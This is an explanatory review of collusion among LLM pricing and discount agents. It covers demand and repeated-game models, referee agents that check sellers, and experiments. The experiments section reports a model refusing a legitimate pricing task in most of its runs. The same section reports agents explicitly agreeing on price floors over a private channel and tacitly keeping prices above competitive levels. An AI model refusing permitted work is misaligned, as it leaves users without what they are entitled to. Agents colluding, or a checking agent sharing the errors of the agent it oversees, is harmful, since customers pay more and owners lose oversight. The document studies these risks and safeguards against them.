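# Collusion among AI agents in sales and discounting systems, and referee agents as a safeguard

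## What pricing agents do and what counts as collusion

Algorithmic pricing is the use of software to set or adjust prices. Airlines, hotels and retailers have used it for decades. More recently, firms have begun using large language models (LLMs) for this. LLMs are AI models that are trained on text and act on written instructions, called prompts. In *AI and collusion* (2026), the UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), expects the practice to bring real benefits, including lower costs for sellers and prices that respond faster to supply and demand. It also warns that rival firms' programs may together keep prices high even if nobody told them to, a risk that worried economists well before LLMs.

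Collusion is explicit when competitors coordinate by agreement or by messages. It is tacit when no agreement exists and prices stay high because each firm responds to the others' prices. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes tacit collusion as firms observing and matching each other's moves without direct communication. Software can be used for both kinds, and the CMA sets out four routes, drawn from the legal scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke. First, rivals may strike an ordinary price-fixing deal and let software carry it out, as two poster sellers on Amazon did. Second, they may all use one supplier's algorithm, which coordinates them without any contact between them (hub-and-spoke collusion). Third, their programs may react to price cuts so predictably that cutting prices is no longer profitable. Fourth, advanced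 systems given only the goal of maximising profit may learn to coordinate by themselves. Most experiments with AI agents investigate this fourth route, which is also where people disagree most about whether "collusion" is the right word.

### The parts of a sales system

An online headphone shop that sells through AI agents might have a pricing agent set its list prices once an hour. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) built pricing agents of this kind in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. In each period, the LLM receives a short instruction to maximise long-run profit, the unit cost, a warning against prices above a certain ceiling, and the notes it wrote one period earlier. It also receives every firm's prices over the last 100 periods, along with its own firm's sales and profits. It then writes out its reasoning, updates its notes and sets a price. It can communicate with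 the rival's agent only through prices.

Customers may end up paying less than the list price. A discount agent deals with customers and may grant reductions, credits, refunds or free items. For example, if a customer complains that a parcel arrived late, the agent might take ten dollars off the next order. The shop may also let customers haggle, with one agent bargaining for the shop and perhaps another for the customer. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) models a sale between two such agents. The buyer's agent expresses interest and makes a first offer, and the two agents then take turns until the buyer accepts, the buyer walks away or the rounds run out.

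A person or another system must approve requests that selling agents may not grant alone, such as 40% off a bulk order. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave this role to an AI agent with the title of CEO in a small shop that other AI agents ran. The CEO agent's rules required its approval for all financial decisions and forbade any price that gave a margin below 50%. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop's first phase, in which a single agent kept the stock, set the prices and tried to avoid bankruptcy, with no second agent to approve its decisions.

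### Who loses

Three different things can go wrong in the headphone shop, and discussions of "collusion" often run them together.

The shop's pricing agent and the agents of competing shops may keep prices high. Customers lose, while the owners of all the shops gain.

Within a firm, the discount agent and the agent that should check it may let bad deals through, either because they act together or because they make the same mistake. Both cases count as collusion inside the firm if the term is used loosely enough to include shared error. The owner loses money, and the customers who asked for the discounts benefit.

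In a negotiation, one side's agent may be weaker than the other's. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of LLM negotiators, sorts models into types by how they bargain. The "accepters" keep a warm and accommodating tone while drifting toward the other side's price. A buyer or seller who uses such an agent gets a worse price. This is exploitation, and it requires no coordination.

The difference matters because a safeguard against one harm can worsen another. A checker that blocks deep discounts protects the owner but doesn't help customers who face high prices across the whole market. If every shop installs the same checker, those customers may be worse off.

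### What "referee agent" means

Here, a referee agent is an agent or program, separate from the selling agents, that checks their prices, discounts or messages and can flag, block or penalise them. The field has no standard term for this. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, uses the term "regulator", and one version of it is a formula that subtracts a penalty from a firm's profit and involves no AI. Idowu and colleagues write about overseers and whistleblower agents. *Agoran* (2025), a design for a marketplace in which agents negotiate over mobile-network resources, has a "judicial branch" in which an LLM compares each message with a library of known collusion patterns. Offenders receive an automatic fine that temporarily reduces their influence.

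A model called a "judge" is not always a referee in the sense used here. The judge in *The Automated but Risky Game* only determines whether the buyer has accepted, refused or wants to keep negotiating. It does not assess whether the deal is fair or ruinous.

### The standard model of two competing firms

Judging whether a price is too high requires knowing what it would have been under competition, which nobody knows exactly in real markets. Many experiments therefore put their agents in the same small artificial market. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) used it in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* for programs that learn by trial and error, Fish and colleagues adopted it for LLMs, and *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) calls it the field's standard benchmark environment.

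Two firms sell similar but not identical products. In each period both set a price at the same moment, and each customer then buys from firm 1, buys from firm 2 or buys nothing. With 100 potential customers, firm $i$ sells

$$q_i = 100 \cdot \frac{e^{(a-p_i)/\mu}}{e^{(a-p_1)/\mu} + e^{(a-p_2)/\mu} + e^{a_0/\mu}}$$

Economists call this logit demand. Each of the three terms in the denominator is a score for how attractive one option is, and a firm's share of the customers is its own score divided by the total. The symbols mean the following:

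- $p_i$ is the price that firm $i$ charges.
- $a$ is the quality of the product, 2 for both firms.
- $a_0$ is the appeal of the outside option, which is to buy from neither firm. It is 0, so the last term equals 1.
- $\mu$ is the degree of differentiation, 0.25. It measures how far customers' tastes tie them to one product or the other. As $\mu$ shrinks toward zero the products become perfect substitutes, and the slightest undercut takes nearly all the rival's customers.

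Each unit costs $c = 1$ to supply, so firm $i$ earns a profit of $\pi_i = (p_i - 1)\,q_i$ per period.

Two prices in this market serve as yardsticks. The competitive price is the one-shot Nash price: no firm gains by changing its own price while the other keeps its price. To find it, Garra takes the derivative of a firm's profit with respect to its own price and sets it to zero. Writing $s$ for the firm's share of the 100 customers, this gives

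$$p^N = c + \frac{\mu}{1-s}$$

The monopoly price maximises the two firms' joint profit. The derivation is the same except that both prices now move together:

$$p^M = c + \frac{\mu}{1-2s}$$

The formulas differ only in the 2. A firm that raises its price alone loses some customers to its rival and some to the outside option. An owner of both firms loses only the customers who stop buying altogether, so it can profitably charge more.

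Since $s$ depends on the price, a computer has to search for the solution. At a common price of 1.473, each firm serves 47.14% of the customers, and $1 + 0.25/0.5286$ gives back 1.473. At 1.925, each serves 36.49%, and $1 + 0.25/0.2703$ gives back 1.925. These two prices are the benchmarks, and *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports the same figures in dollars.

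The competitive price is 47% above cost because the firms' products differ. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) explains that product differences leave each firm some market power, which typically keeps the equilibrium price above cost. If all customers instead went to the cheapest seller, competition would push the price down to about 1, the level of cost. If both firms adopted the 50% margin rule from Anthropic's shop, they could not charge the competitive price. The lowest price allowed would be 1.50 if the margin were calculated on cost, or 2.00, which is above the monopoly price, if it were calculated as a share of the price.

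Researchers usually condense an outcome into one number, the profit gain:

$$\Delta = \frac{\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

Here $\pi$ is the average profit per firm, and $\pi^N$ and $\pi^M$ are the profits per firm at the competitive and the monopoly price. A value of 0 means competition and 1 means monopoly. Filling in the formulas for four common prices gives:

| Price both firms charge | Sales per firm | Customers who buy nothing | Profit per firm | Profit gain |
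|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 (competitive) | 47.1 | 5.7 | 22.3 | 0 |
| 1.70 | 43.5 | 13.1 | 30.4 | 0.71 |
| 1.925 (monopoly) | 36.5 | 27.0 | 33.7 | 1 |
| 2.35 | 16.5 | 67.0 | 22.3 | 0 |

At a price of 1.70, halfway between the competitive and monopoly benchmarks, the firms collect 71% of the extra profit: $(30.4 - 22.3)/(33.7 - 22.3) = 0.71$. Profit rises steeply just above the competitive price and flattens near its peak, so firms can collect most of the extra profit at prices well below the monopoly price. For the same reason, collusion scores from different papers may not be comparable. Garra computes the index from prices, which gives this market a score of 0.50 instead of 0.71.

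The bottom row shows how the profit gain can mislead. At a price of 2.35, so many customers have left that each firm earns only its competitive profit, so the index is zero even though the remaining buyers pay 60% more than under competition. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes that the index turns negative when prices rise far enough above the monopoly level, just as it does when they fall below the competitive level. That paper puts four firms in the same market, which moves the competitive and monopoly prices to 1.33 and 2.05. A price of 1.40 would therefore be above the competitive level with four firms but below it with two.

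### Why a high price does not prove collusion

High prices in this market are hard to sustain. If both firms charge 1.925 and one cuts its price to 1.66, its profit for that period rises from 33.7 to 41.2, while its rival's falls to 20.0. If neither firm undercuts the other despite this gain, there must be a reason.

Calvano and colleagues follow the economist Joseph Harrington in using "collusion" only when firms reward each other for keeping prices high and punish any firm that cuts them, so that keeping prices high is each firm's best choice. By that standard, a supracompetitive price (any price above the competitive one, whatever its cause) may result from collusion but does not prove it.

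An observer first has to know the firms' costs. A price of 1.70 is halfway between the competitive price and the monopoly price if a unit costs 1, but it is the competitive price if a unit costs 1.26. Experimenters set the cost themselves, but outsiders studying a real market generally have to estimate it.

A poor model of demand can also produce high prices. A program might estimate how its sales respond to its own price while ignoring the rival. At 1.70, if one firm alone raises its price by a cent, it loses about one sale per 100 potential customers. If both firms raise their prices by a cent, each loses only about 0.23. A program whose records mostly show the two prices moving together will therefore estimate that price hardly affects sales, and will charge more. In the extreme case where the prices always move together, it will end up charging the monopoly price of 1.925. Calvano and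 colleagues cite earlier work that named this "collusion by mistake". *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies high prices that come from faulty demand models, and checks its results in a more realistic model of the US apartment rental market.

High prices can also result from weak learning. Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak studied programs that set output quantities by Q-learning, a trial-and-error method in which a program learns the long-run value of each action in each situation. The programs held output down, which kept prices up. Calvano and colleagues point out that this effect was even larger for short-sighted programs with no memory of past moves. Such programs cannot punish rivals, so they had probably failed to learn the best strategy rather than learned to collude. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under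 asynchronous price updating*, found that high prices among memoryless programs depend heavily on timing. The programs gradually begin to move together when they update at the same moment, and the effect disappears when their updates are mostly independent.

*Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) models two firms that care only about current profit, estimate demand with textbook statistics, and have no channel for explicit or tacit coordination. Their prices converge to the competitive level in the long run, but along the way both firms repeatedly charge collusive prices and then cut them again. During one of these episodes, the firms would look like a cartel to an outsider. High prices also don't require misconduct or error by both firms. Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, describes a case in which one firm prices non-competitively while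 the other competes, and argues that this is not collusion either.

Some researchers don't use the strict definition. Fish and colleagues call any supracompetitive outcome algorithmic collusion if learning algorithms reach it without humans designing them to. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) also uses the term for the outcome alone, but warns readers not to conflate the two ideas. The broad usage has some merit, since customers pay 1.70 whatever the mechanism. But which remedy could work depends on the mechanism. If high prices come from a mistake, better demand estimates would fix them, but they wouldn't remove a punishment strategy.

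When both firms' programs make the same mistake, the firms may leave it uncorrected because it can raise their profits. At a price of 1.70, each firm earns 30.4 instead of 22.3, and an owner who sees profits rise by about a third has little reason to look for an error. Calvano and colleagues worry less about mistakes because they think firms would quickly drop programs that grossly fail to optimise, but that seems too optimistic in this case.

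## What theory predicts when separate agents set prices or approve discounts

A firm that undercuts a rival charging the monopoly price earns more that period. According to the oldest explanation, it might hold back because the two firms will meet again next period, when the rival can retaliate.

### Reward and punishment

In the two-firm market, each firm earns 33.7 per round when both charge 1.925. A firm that undercuts at the most profitable price, about 1.66, earns 41.2 in that round. Suppose both firms charge 1.925 until one of them cuts its price, then charge the competitive price of 1.473 forever. Each firm earns 22.3 in every round after the first cut.

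How much a firm cares about those later losses depends on its discount factor $\delta$, the value today of one unit of profit next round. Staying high forever is worth $33.7/(1-\delta)$. Undercutting is worth 41.2 now and 22.3 in every later round. Staying high is at least as good when

$$\frac{33.7}{1-\delta} \ge 41.2 + \frac{22.3\,\delta}{1-\delta} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \delta \ge \frac{41.2-33.7}{41.2-22.3}$$

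The last fraction is 0.397 with these rounded profits and 0.393 with unrounded ones. So a firm keeps its price high if it values a dollar next round at about 39 cents or more today.

The threat is credible because 1.473 is the best reply to a rival who charges 1.473, so neither firm gains by leaving the price war alone. The war also doesn't have to last forever. An undercut gains 7.4, and each round of war costs 11.5 compared with staying high, so a single round is enough to deter a sufficiently patient firm. The same arithmetic gives the patience that other cases require:

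| Case | Smallest discount factor that sustains the price |
|---|---|
| Two firms at 1.70, permanent price war | 0.17 |
| Two firms at 1.925, permanent price war | 0.39 |
| Four firms at their monopoly price of 2.05, permanent price war | 0.56 |
| Two firms at 1.925, price war of one round | 0.65 |
| Two firms at 1.925, permanent price war, but the rival takes ten rounds to notice a cut | 0.91 |

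A shop that reprices daily has a discount factor above 0.999 at any ordinary interest rate, so impatience alone will rarely stop it from colluding. Slow detection can matter when products are short-lived. A firm that expects a 10% chance each round that its product will disappear has a discount factor of at most 0.90, which is below the minimum in the last row.

An LLM's patience presumably comes mostly from its instructions. Fish and colleagues, for example, told their agents to maximise long-run profit, and the agents kept prices high partly to avoid price wars. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that pairs of similar, patient LLM agents sustained high prices. Differences between the agents weakened this effect, though a difference in model size alone did not.

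The main weakness of this theory is that it permits almost any outcome. Under results called folk theorems, as summarised in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024), any pair of prices that gives both sellers at least their competitive profit can be an equilibrium of the repeated game. Two patient firms could settle at 1.925 or at 1.70, or compete forever. The condition on $\delta$ gives the circumstances in which a high price can last, but it doesn't explain how two programs that never communicate would arrive at the same one. We need experiments to find that out, and in Calvano and colleagues' experiments, Q-learning programs did find punishment strategies by trial and error.

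### High prices without threats

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that some high prices would remain even if a regulator tried to prevent collusion by banning pricing programs that contain threats.

In their basic market, the cheaper seller gets every customer, and sellers with equal prices split the market. Supply costs nothing, and sellers can set prices in small steps up to a maximum of 1. Customers buy at any price up to that maximum, so 1 is the monopoly price. Competition would push the price to within two steps of zero.

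The first seller to enter, the learner, installs an algorithm with a "no-regret" guarantee. Regret is the difference between what the best single price would have earned against the rival's actual prices and what the algorithm did earn:

$$R(T) = \max_{p} \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(p, q_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(p_t, q_t)$$

Here $p_t$ is the learner's price in round $t$, $q_t$ is the rival's price and $u$ is the learner's profit. The guarantee means that average regret per round, $R(T)/T$, shrinks to zero whatever the rival does. Many standard learning methods have this property, and using one looks like ordinary good business. The second seller then chooses a rule that draws its price from the same probability distribution every round. This seller never reacts to the learner's prices, so it can't punish the learner.

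A small example shows why prices stay high anyway. Suppose prices are in whole cents up to 100, and the second seller charges 100 half the time and 49 half the time. The learner could charge 48 and sell in every round, earning 48, or charge 99 and sell only when its rival charges 100, earning 49.5 on average. No other price earns more, so the learner settles at 99. The second seller then sells at 49 in half the rounds and earns 24.5 on average. Customers pay an average of 74 cents, although competition would have cut the price to a cent or two.

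The second seller can do better by spreading its prices more finely. Suppose it charges more than $p$ with probability $1/(ep)$ for $p$ between $1/e$ and 1, with prices now expressed as fractions of the maximum. The learner then earns about the same from undercutting at any price in that range, and a slight change in the probabilities makes the top price its most profitable choice. Each seller earns $1/e$, or about 0.37, and the average price is $2/e$, about 0.74 of the monopoly price. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues report numerical evidence for the same figure, but their theorems guarantee only a small constant share of the monopoly price, so "near monopoly" overstates what they prove.

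The second seller's fixed rule earns more over time because it gives up a short-run gain. When the learner charges 99, the second seller could charge 98 and earn 98 in that round. But if it did so regularly, the learner would find that charging 97 earns more, and prices would keep falling.

This market does not fit easily with the definition that Calvano and colleagues took from Harrington, under which rewards and punishments distinguish collusion from a mere failure to optimise. Neither program contains a threat, and both sellers may be doing as well as they can. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that a fixed rule can form an equilibrium with a learner that meets a stricter standard, "no swap regret", which means the learner could not have gained by going back and replacing every use of one price with another. In that equilibrium, neither seller would profit from switching algorithms.

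If we counted the learner's downward adjustment as a punishment, we would also have to count any shop that matches a competitor's lower price as punishing it, and price matching is the behaviour competition law wants. Testing each seller separately is more promising. A constant price of 98 would have earned the second seller four times as much against the same rival prices, so its regret is enormous. Hartline, Long and Zhang have proposed auditing pricing programs for the stricter kind of regret, and this seller would fail. That fits Hartline's objection that only one of the two firms is pricing non-competitively. I think this is the better test, although it means punishing a firm for passing up profits that would have vanished if it had pursued them.

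The result has limits. Prices become competitive if both sellers use algorithms without swap regret or, in this market, if both use common "mean-based" learning methods, which favour whatever has done best on average so far. The theorems also assume two sellers and a fixed number of buyers, whereas in the headphone market 27% of customers buy nothing at the monopoly price. More sellers may also lower prices. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) cites a proof by Nadav and Piliouras that prices approach the competitive level as the number of sellers grows, provided they all use no-regret strategies.

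### Two sellers that ask the same model

Competing shops may also buy their pricing advice from the same AI company. Cao and Hu (2026), in *LLM Collusion*, model two sellers who ask the same LLM whether to charge a high or a low price and always follow its advice. A parameter $r$ between 1 and 2 sets how profitable high prices are. With $r = 1.5$, the profits per round are:

| | Rival charges high | Rival charges low |
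|---|---|---|
| Seller charges high | 3 | 1.5 |
| Seller charges low | 3.5 | 2 |

A low price earns 0.5 more whatever the rival does, so two independent sellers would both charge low and earn 2.

The LLM's propensity $\theta$ is the probability that it leans towards high prices in a given round, and this lean is the same for both sellers. Its output fidelity $\rho$ is the probability that the advice a seller receives matches that lean. Fidelity is high when a firm sets the LLM's "temperature", which controls the randomness of its output, close to zero, as firms often do to get consistent answers. A seller who sometimes ignores the advice lowers the effective fidelity.

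The AI company periodically retrains the model on the sellers' prices and profits. $\theta$ rises if high-price advice earned more on average than low-price advice, and falls otherwise. When $\theta = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.85$, a seller who receives high-price advice has a rival with the same advice 74.5% of the time, and earns $0.745 \times 3 + 0.255 \times 1.5 = 2.62$ on average. A seller who receives low-price advice earns $0.745 \times 2 + 0.255 \times 3.5 = 2.38$. High prices appear to pay better, so retraining pushes $\theta$ up. With $\rho = 0.7$, the averages are 2.37 for high-price advice and 2.63 for low-price advice, so retraining pushes $\theta$ down.

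The comparison misleads each seller, who would always earn more by charging a low price. High-price advice scores well because the rival tends to receive it too. This is close to "collusion by mistake", except that here the shared model makes the two prices move together. Neither seller punishes the other, so the outcome does not meet the strict definition of collusion. The June 2026 revision of the paper drops "collusion" from its title, which is now *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture*.

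High prices can become stable only if fidelity exceeds a threshold:

$$\rho_c = \frac{1+\sqrt{(2-r)/r}}{2}$$

For $r = 1.5$, this threshold is about 0.789. Below it, the model ends up recommending low prices regardless of its starting point. Above it, the result depends on the starting point. At $\rho = 0.85$, a model that starts with $\theta$ below 0.154 drifts to low prices, and one that starts higher settles at $\theta = 0.846$. Sellers then charge the high price about 74% of the time, and the occasional low prices make the pattern harder to detect. The model reaches high prices every time, from any starting point strictly between 0 and 1, only when fidelity is perfect.

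Retraining less often makes this outcome more likely, because larger batches of data average out the random variation that might push the model towards low prices. Cao and Hu simulated 20 runs for each batch size at $\rho = 0.85$, all starting from $\theta = 0.5$. The share that ended with high prices was 15% when the model retrained after every round, 70% after every 4 rounds, 95% after every 16 and 100% after every 64.

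The retraining step is the part of this theory that fits real markets least well. It requires the AI company to train on sellers' commercial results, but the data policies that Cao and Hu cite mostly concern consumer accounts or developers who opt in. The theory also assumes that the AI advises both sellers without using their price histories, which real pricing agents usually have. Cao and Hu add in the revision that using different AI providers, adding noise or following the advice less faithfully pushes the market towards competition. Using different providers may help less than hoped, however, because their models are trained on overlapping texts and sometimes on each other's outputs.

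Correlated predictions can hurt customers even without retraining. In *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing*, Jo, Creel and colleagues (2025) model firms that use algorithms to predict what each customer will pay. Customers are worse off when the firms' predictions are more correlated. As customers become more sensitive to price, firms gain more from giving up some accuracy for coordination.

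### A supervisor who can be bought

Inside a firm, a seller might collude with the person or program that checks it. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), a working paper published in 1986, sets out the standard model of this problem. In the model, a principal owns the firm, an agent does the work, and a supervisor sees things about the agent's work that the principal can't.

If the principal could observe every payment between the other two, it could simply pay the supervisor a fixed salary, and the supervisor would gain nothing by lying. This fails when payments are hidden, because a supervisor on a fixed salary loses nothing by staying silent and can charge for it.

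Suppose a salesman at the headphone shop gives a friend an unjustified $100 discount and receives $30 from the friend in return. His supervisor has proof, and a report would cost the salesman his $30. If the owner pays $10 for a report, the salesman can offer the supervisor $20 for silence, which leaves both of them $10 better off than if the supervisor had reported. Any reward below $30 leaves room for such a deal. With a $31 reward, the salesman would have to offer more than the $30 he would lose from a report.

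In general, if the agent stands to lose $B$ and each hidden dollar is worth $k$ dollars to the supervisor, the reward $R$ must satisfy

$$R > kB$$

Hidden payments often take the form of favours, which may be worth less to the supervisor than they cost the agent. If $k$ is 0.6, a reward just above $18 is enough. Harsher penalties raise the reward needed. If a report would lose the salesman a job he values at $5,000, he would pay up to $5,000 to prevent it, and the owner would have to outbid him. Large rewards also tempt supervisors to invent offences wherever they can fake the proof.

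Tirole gives an example in which supervision becomes worthless. A supervisor samples a worker's output for faulty pieces, while the owner sees only that the goods have arrived. Because the supervisor can always understate the faults and share the gain with the worker, the owner learns nothing and would do better not to hire a supervisor. Supervision regains some value if the owner can later observe a result linked to quality, such as customer returns, and tie the supervisor's pay to it. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds the case in which the agent pays the supervisor in advance not to monitor.

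Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier as evidence that such coalitions exist. Crozier found that foremen in French state enterprises mostly sided with their workers. Tirole suggests moving supervisors regularly, hiring outsiders and replacing judgment with impersonal rules, since long relationships make hidden bargains easier to keep. He also admits that someone would have to monitor the outsiders.

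An AI referee can have a reason to approve bad discounts even if it has no use for money. If its instructions reward closed sales or satisfied customers, as the discount agent's do, the two agents have the same goal and the discount agent doesn't need to bribe the referee. The owner can fix this by giving the referee a different goal.

Shared errors are harder to fix. Suppose a discount agent wrongly accepts 10% of bad requests, and a referee does the same. If their errors are independent, 1% of bad requests get past both. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, 5.5% do, and if they always err together, all 10% do. Raising the reward doesn't help, because a referee that mistakes a bad discount for a good one has nothing to report. Replacing the referee with a fresh copy of the same model would break up a hidden bargain but leave the error in place. A different model, or a referee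 with access to other information such as the order records, might catch the error. A fixed rule, such as a minimum margin, guards against both bribery and shared error, but it can also block deep discounts that deserve approval.

### How much price discretion to give

Firms faced this last problem with human sales staff long before AI. *Decentralization, Hierarchies, and Incentives* (Mookherjee, 2006) describes a trade-off in which delegating decisions reduces the owner's control, but centralizing them makes the firm less flexible when communication is expensive. A salesperson knows things about the customer that the owner doesn't, but may also want a different price.

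Suppose the ideal price for an order of headphones varies evenly between $80 and $120, and only the discount agent can tell what it is. The agent always wants to charge $10 less than the ideal. Suppose also that the owner's loss grows with the square of the pricing error, as it roughly does near the peak of a profit curve. A fixed price of $100 gives an average squared error of 133. Full discretion gives 100, so the owner does better with the biased agent than with a fixed price. A price floor of $90 does better still, at 67. It raises the agent's price to $90 on orders whose ideal price is below $100, which brings the price closer to the ideal on average, and leaves the agent free on all other orders. The best floor rises with the agent's bias. At a bias of $20, the best floor is $100 and the agent charges exactly that on every order, so the owner no longer gains from giving it discretion.

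In some settings the right limit on an agent's prices is a maximum. In *Price Authority under Competing Organizations*, Andreu, Neven and colleagues (2021) study sales managers who bear the effort of selling and therefore want prices that are too high. Competing firms in their model respond with a maximum price, which binds more often when products are close substitutes and less often when demand is volatile. If the firms maximise their joint profit and selling takes little effort, they set a minimum price, because they want prices near the monopoly level. A minimum price that limits discounts can therefore protect an owner from an overgenerous agent or help a group of firms keep prices up, and an outsider who sees only the minimum can't tell which purpose it serves.

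A firm may also believe it has kept control when it hasn't. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions, which depends on who has the information. If an owner requires a referee agent to approve every discount above 20%, but the referee knows only what the discount agent tells it about the customer, the discount agent still makes most of the decisions.

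## Experiments in which pricing agents compete

In theory, two patient firms can end up at almost any price between the competitive and the monopoly level. Researchers have let pricing agents compete in artificial markets to see which prices they reach.

The best-known early experiments used Q-learning. The programs of Calvano and colleagues (2020) learned to punish a price cut over several periods, less harshly each period, and then to return to the high price. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) doubted that this matters in practice. Fish and colleagues cite them for the objections that such programs need long and costly training and that competitors can easily exploit them. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that other trial-and-error programs needed between 100,000 and 10 million periods to settle if they learned only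 from their own profits. For a shop that reprices every hour, 100,000 periods would take more than eleven years.

LLMs come already trained, so a firm can use one straight away. Whether competitors can exploit it remains a fair question.

### Two prompts, two price levels

Fish and colleagues chose GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, after testing how well five models set prices as monopolists, since a model that fails at this would be little use against a competitor. GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all three of its runs, and none of the other four models ever found it. Claude 2.1, an early Anthropic model, refused the task in two of its three runs.

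Fish and colleagues then had two GPT-4 agents compete in the standard two-firm market for 300 periods, and ran this experiment 21 times with each of two prompts. Both prompts made long-run profit the top priority and encouraged the agent to explore many strategies. The "profit prompt" also told the agent not to do anything that undermines profitability. The "undercutting prompt" allowed risky or aggressive experiments and mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales. Neither prompt mentioned retaliation or coordination.

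Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. With the undercutting prompt, the agents charged 1.69 on average over the last 50 periods and earned 28.6 each, a profit gain of 0.55. With the profit prompt, they charged substantially more, sometimes above the monopoly price of 1.925, and earned close to the monopoly profit. The gap doesn't come from a lack of information, since agents with either prompt always answered yes when Fish and colleagues asked whether undercutting a competitor typically leads to more sales.

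A shop owner who read the two prompts would have no obvious reason to expect one of them to lead to higher prices. Asking the model wouldn't reveal this either. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT, it answered that it would not help them collude with other sellers.

The main finding held with random changes in demand and products of unequal quality. Garra also found prices above the competitive level in seven runs with the profit prompt and no regulator. When an agent with the profit prompt competed against one with the undercutting prompt, both priced above the competitive level, but the undercutting agent charged less and earned more.

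In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the profit-prompt experiment with GPT-5.2. The agents charged 1.79 on average and earned 27.2 each, a profit gain of 0.43. Two firms that both charged 1.79 in every period would earn 32.5 each, so outcomes must have varied considerably. Some runs may have had unequal prices or prices far above the monopoly level. The more capable model still charged more than the competitive price, but it didn't collude more profitably than GPT-4.

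Fish and colleagues also tried to make the agents less patient by changing the undercutting prompt to describe earlier profit as always preferable to later profit. The average price over 12 runs was 1.685, almost the same as before. The agents' plans mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often, and Fish and colleagues speculate that any talk of the future made the model focus on it. A simpler explanation is that the new wording did not require enough impatience for theory to predict a change. A firm with a discount factor of 0.99 also prefers earlier profit, and in this market a factor of 0.39 is enough to sustain the monopoly price.

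### Worries about price wars

The agents wrote plans in every period, and Fish and colleagues searched the resulting 88,419 sentences for motives. Only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. But an LLM's stated reasons may not determine its price, so they tested whether what the agents wrote affected their prices.

The researchers reset each of the 42 runs to the start of every period from 2 to 13. Each time, they replaced one agent's plans with a sentence, such as a warning that drastic price drops could start a price war. They deleted the agent's other notes, which might have contradicted the sentence, and then let it set a price. Over 3,024 such tests, the agent's price was on average 0.039 higher than its original price for the same period.

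Deleting the notes is unlikely to have raised prices by itself, because prices fell by 0.038 in a second test, when Fish and colleagues deleted the same notes but planted sentences about undercutting. The content of the planted text therefore matters, at least for the next price. The effect is less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, so worries about price wars are probably only part of the explanation.

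Fish and colleagues also estimated how strongly the agents responded to each other's prices. When a rival cut its price by 10 cents, an agent's price in the next period was about 1 cent lower with the profit prompt and about a fifth of a cent lower with the undercutting prompt. With the profit prompt, roughly half of any change in an agent's own price carried over to the next period. The researchers describe the pattern as consistent with rewards and punishments.

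But punishments of this size would not deter undercutting. Suppose both firms charge 1.925 and one permanently cuts its price to 1.66. According to the estimates for the profit prompt, the other firm's price would eventually fall by about 5 cents. The undercutter would still earn about 39 per period instead of 33.7. Because undercutting would be profitable, the agents' behavior is not yet collusion by the strict definition. Perhaps a large cut would provoke a much harsher response than the everyday price changes in the data do. Testing this would require forcing one agent to make such a cut and observing how the other responds.

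### When agents can talk to each other

Fish and colleagues let agents interact only through prices. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a game in which three to eight agents sold goods with the same wholesale price of 10, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When the agents also had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate which agents would serve which niches. By round 3, the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors.

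This is explicit collusion in the ordinary sense, and a company whose managers exchanged such messages would be in serious legal trouble. The agents wrote their agreement down, so nobody needs a statistical test to recognise the collusion.

Anthropic then removed all direct communication. The agents still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public board that listed them, and Anthropic counts this as collusion too. That conclusion needs more evidence, because competition would also lead sellers with equal costs to charge equal prices, at or just above 10, if the products were identical and customers bought from the cheapest seller. Matching would be good for customers at 10.01 but not at 15. Anthropic's account of the game leaves out the price levels, how customers chose between sellers, which models played, how many runs there were, and whether the agents kept to the price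 floors.

Fish and colleagues also cite Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the AI testing company Andon Labs (2026) in which AI agents run competing vending machines. The LLMs had ways to communicate other than prices and used them to collude. Fish and colleagues conclude that collusion could be worse in real markets than in their own experiment. A pricing agent with access to email, for instance, could write to a competitor.

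Communication doesn't guarantee cooperation, however. Anthropic also let agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do worse if everyone does so. Although the agents could talk to each other, they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same moment. Anthropic attributes this to its agents' similarity. Copies of one model in similar situations tend to make the same choice, and whether that choice is cooperative seems to depend on the game.

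### Dividing markets and rigging auctions

Competitors can also raise prices by dividing markets between them. *Who Leads and Who Collects* summarises an experiment by Lin and colleagues (2024) in which two LLM agents, acting as firms, chose how much to produce of two goods. Each firm could make one of the goods more cheaply than its rival. Without communicating, each withdrew from the market for the good that its rival made more cheaply.

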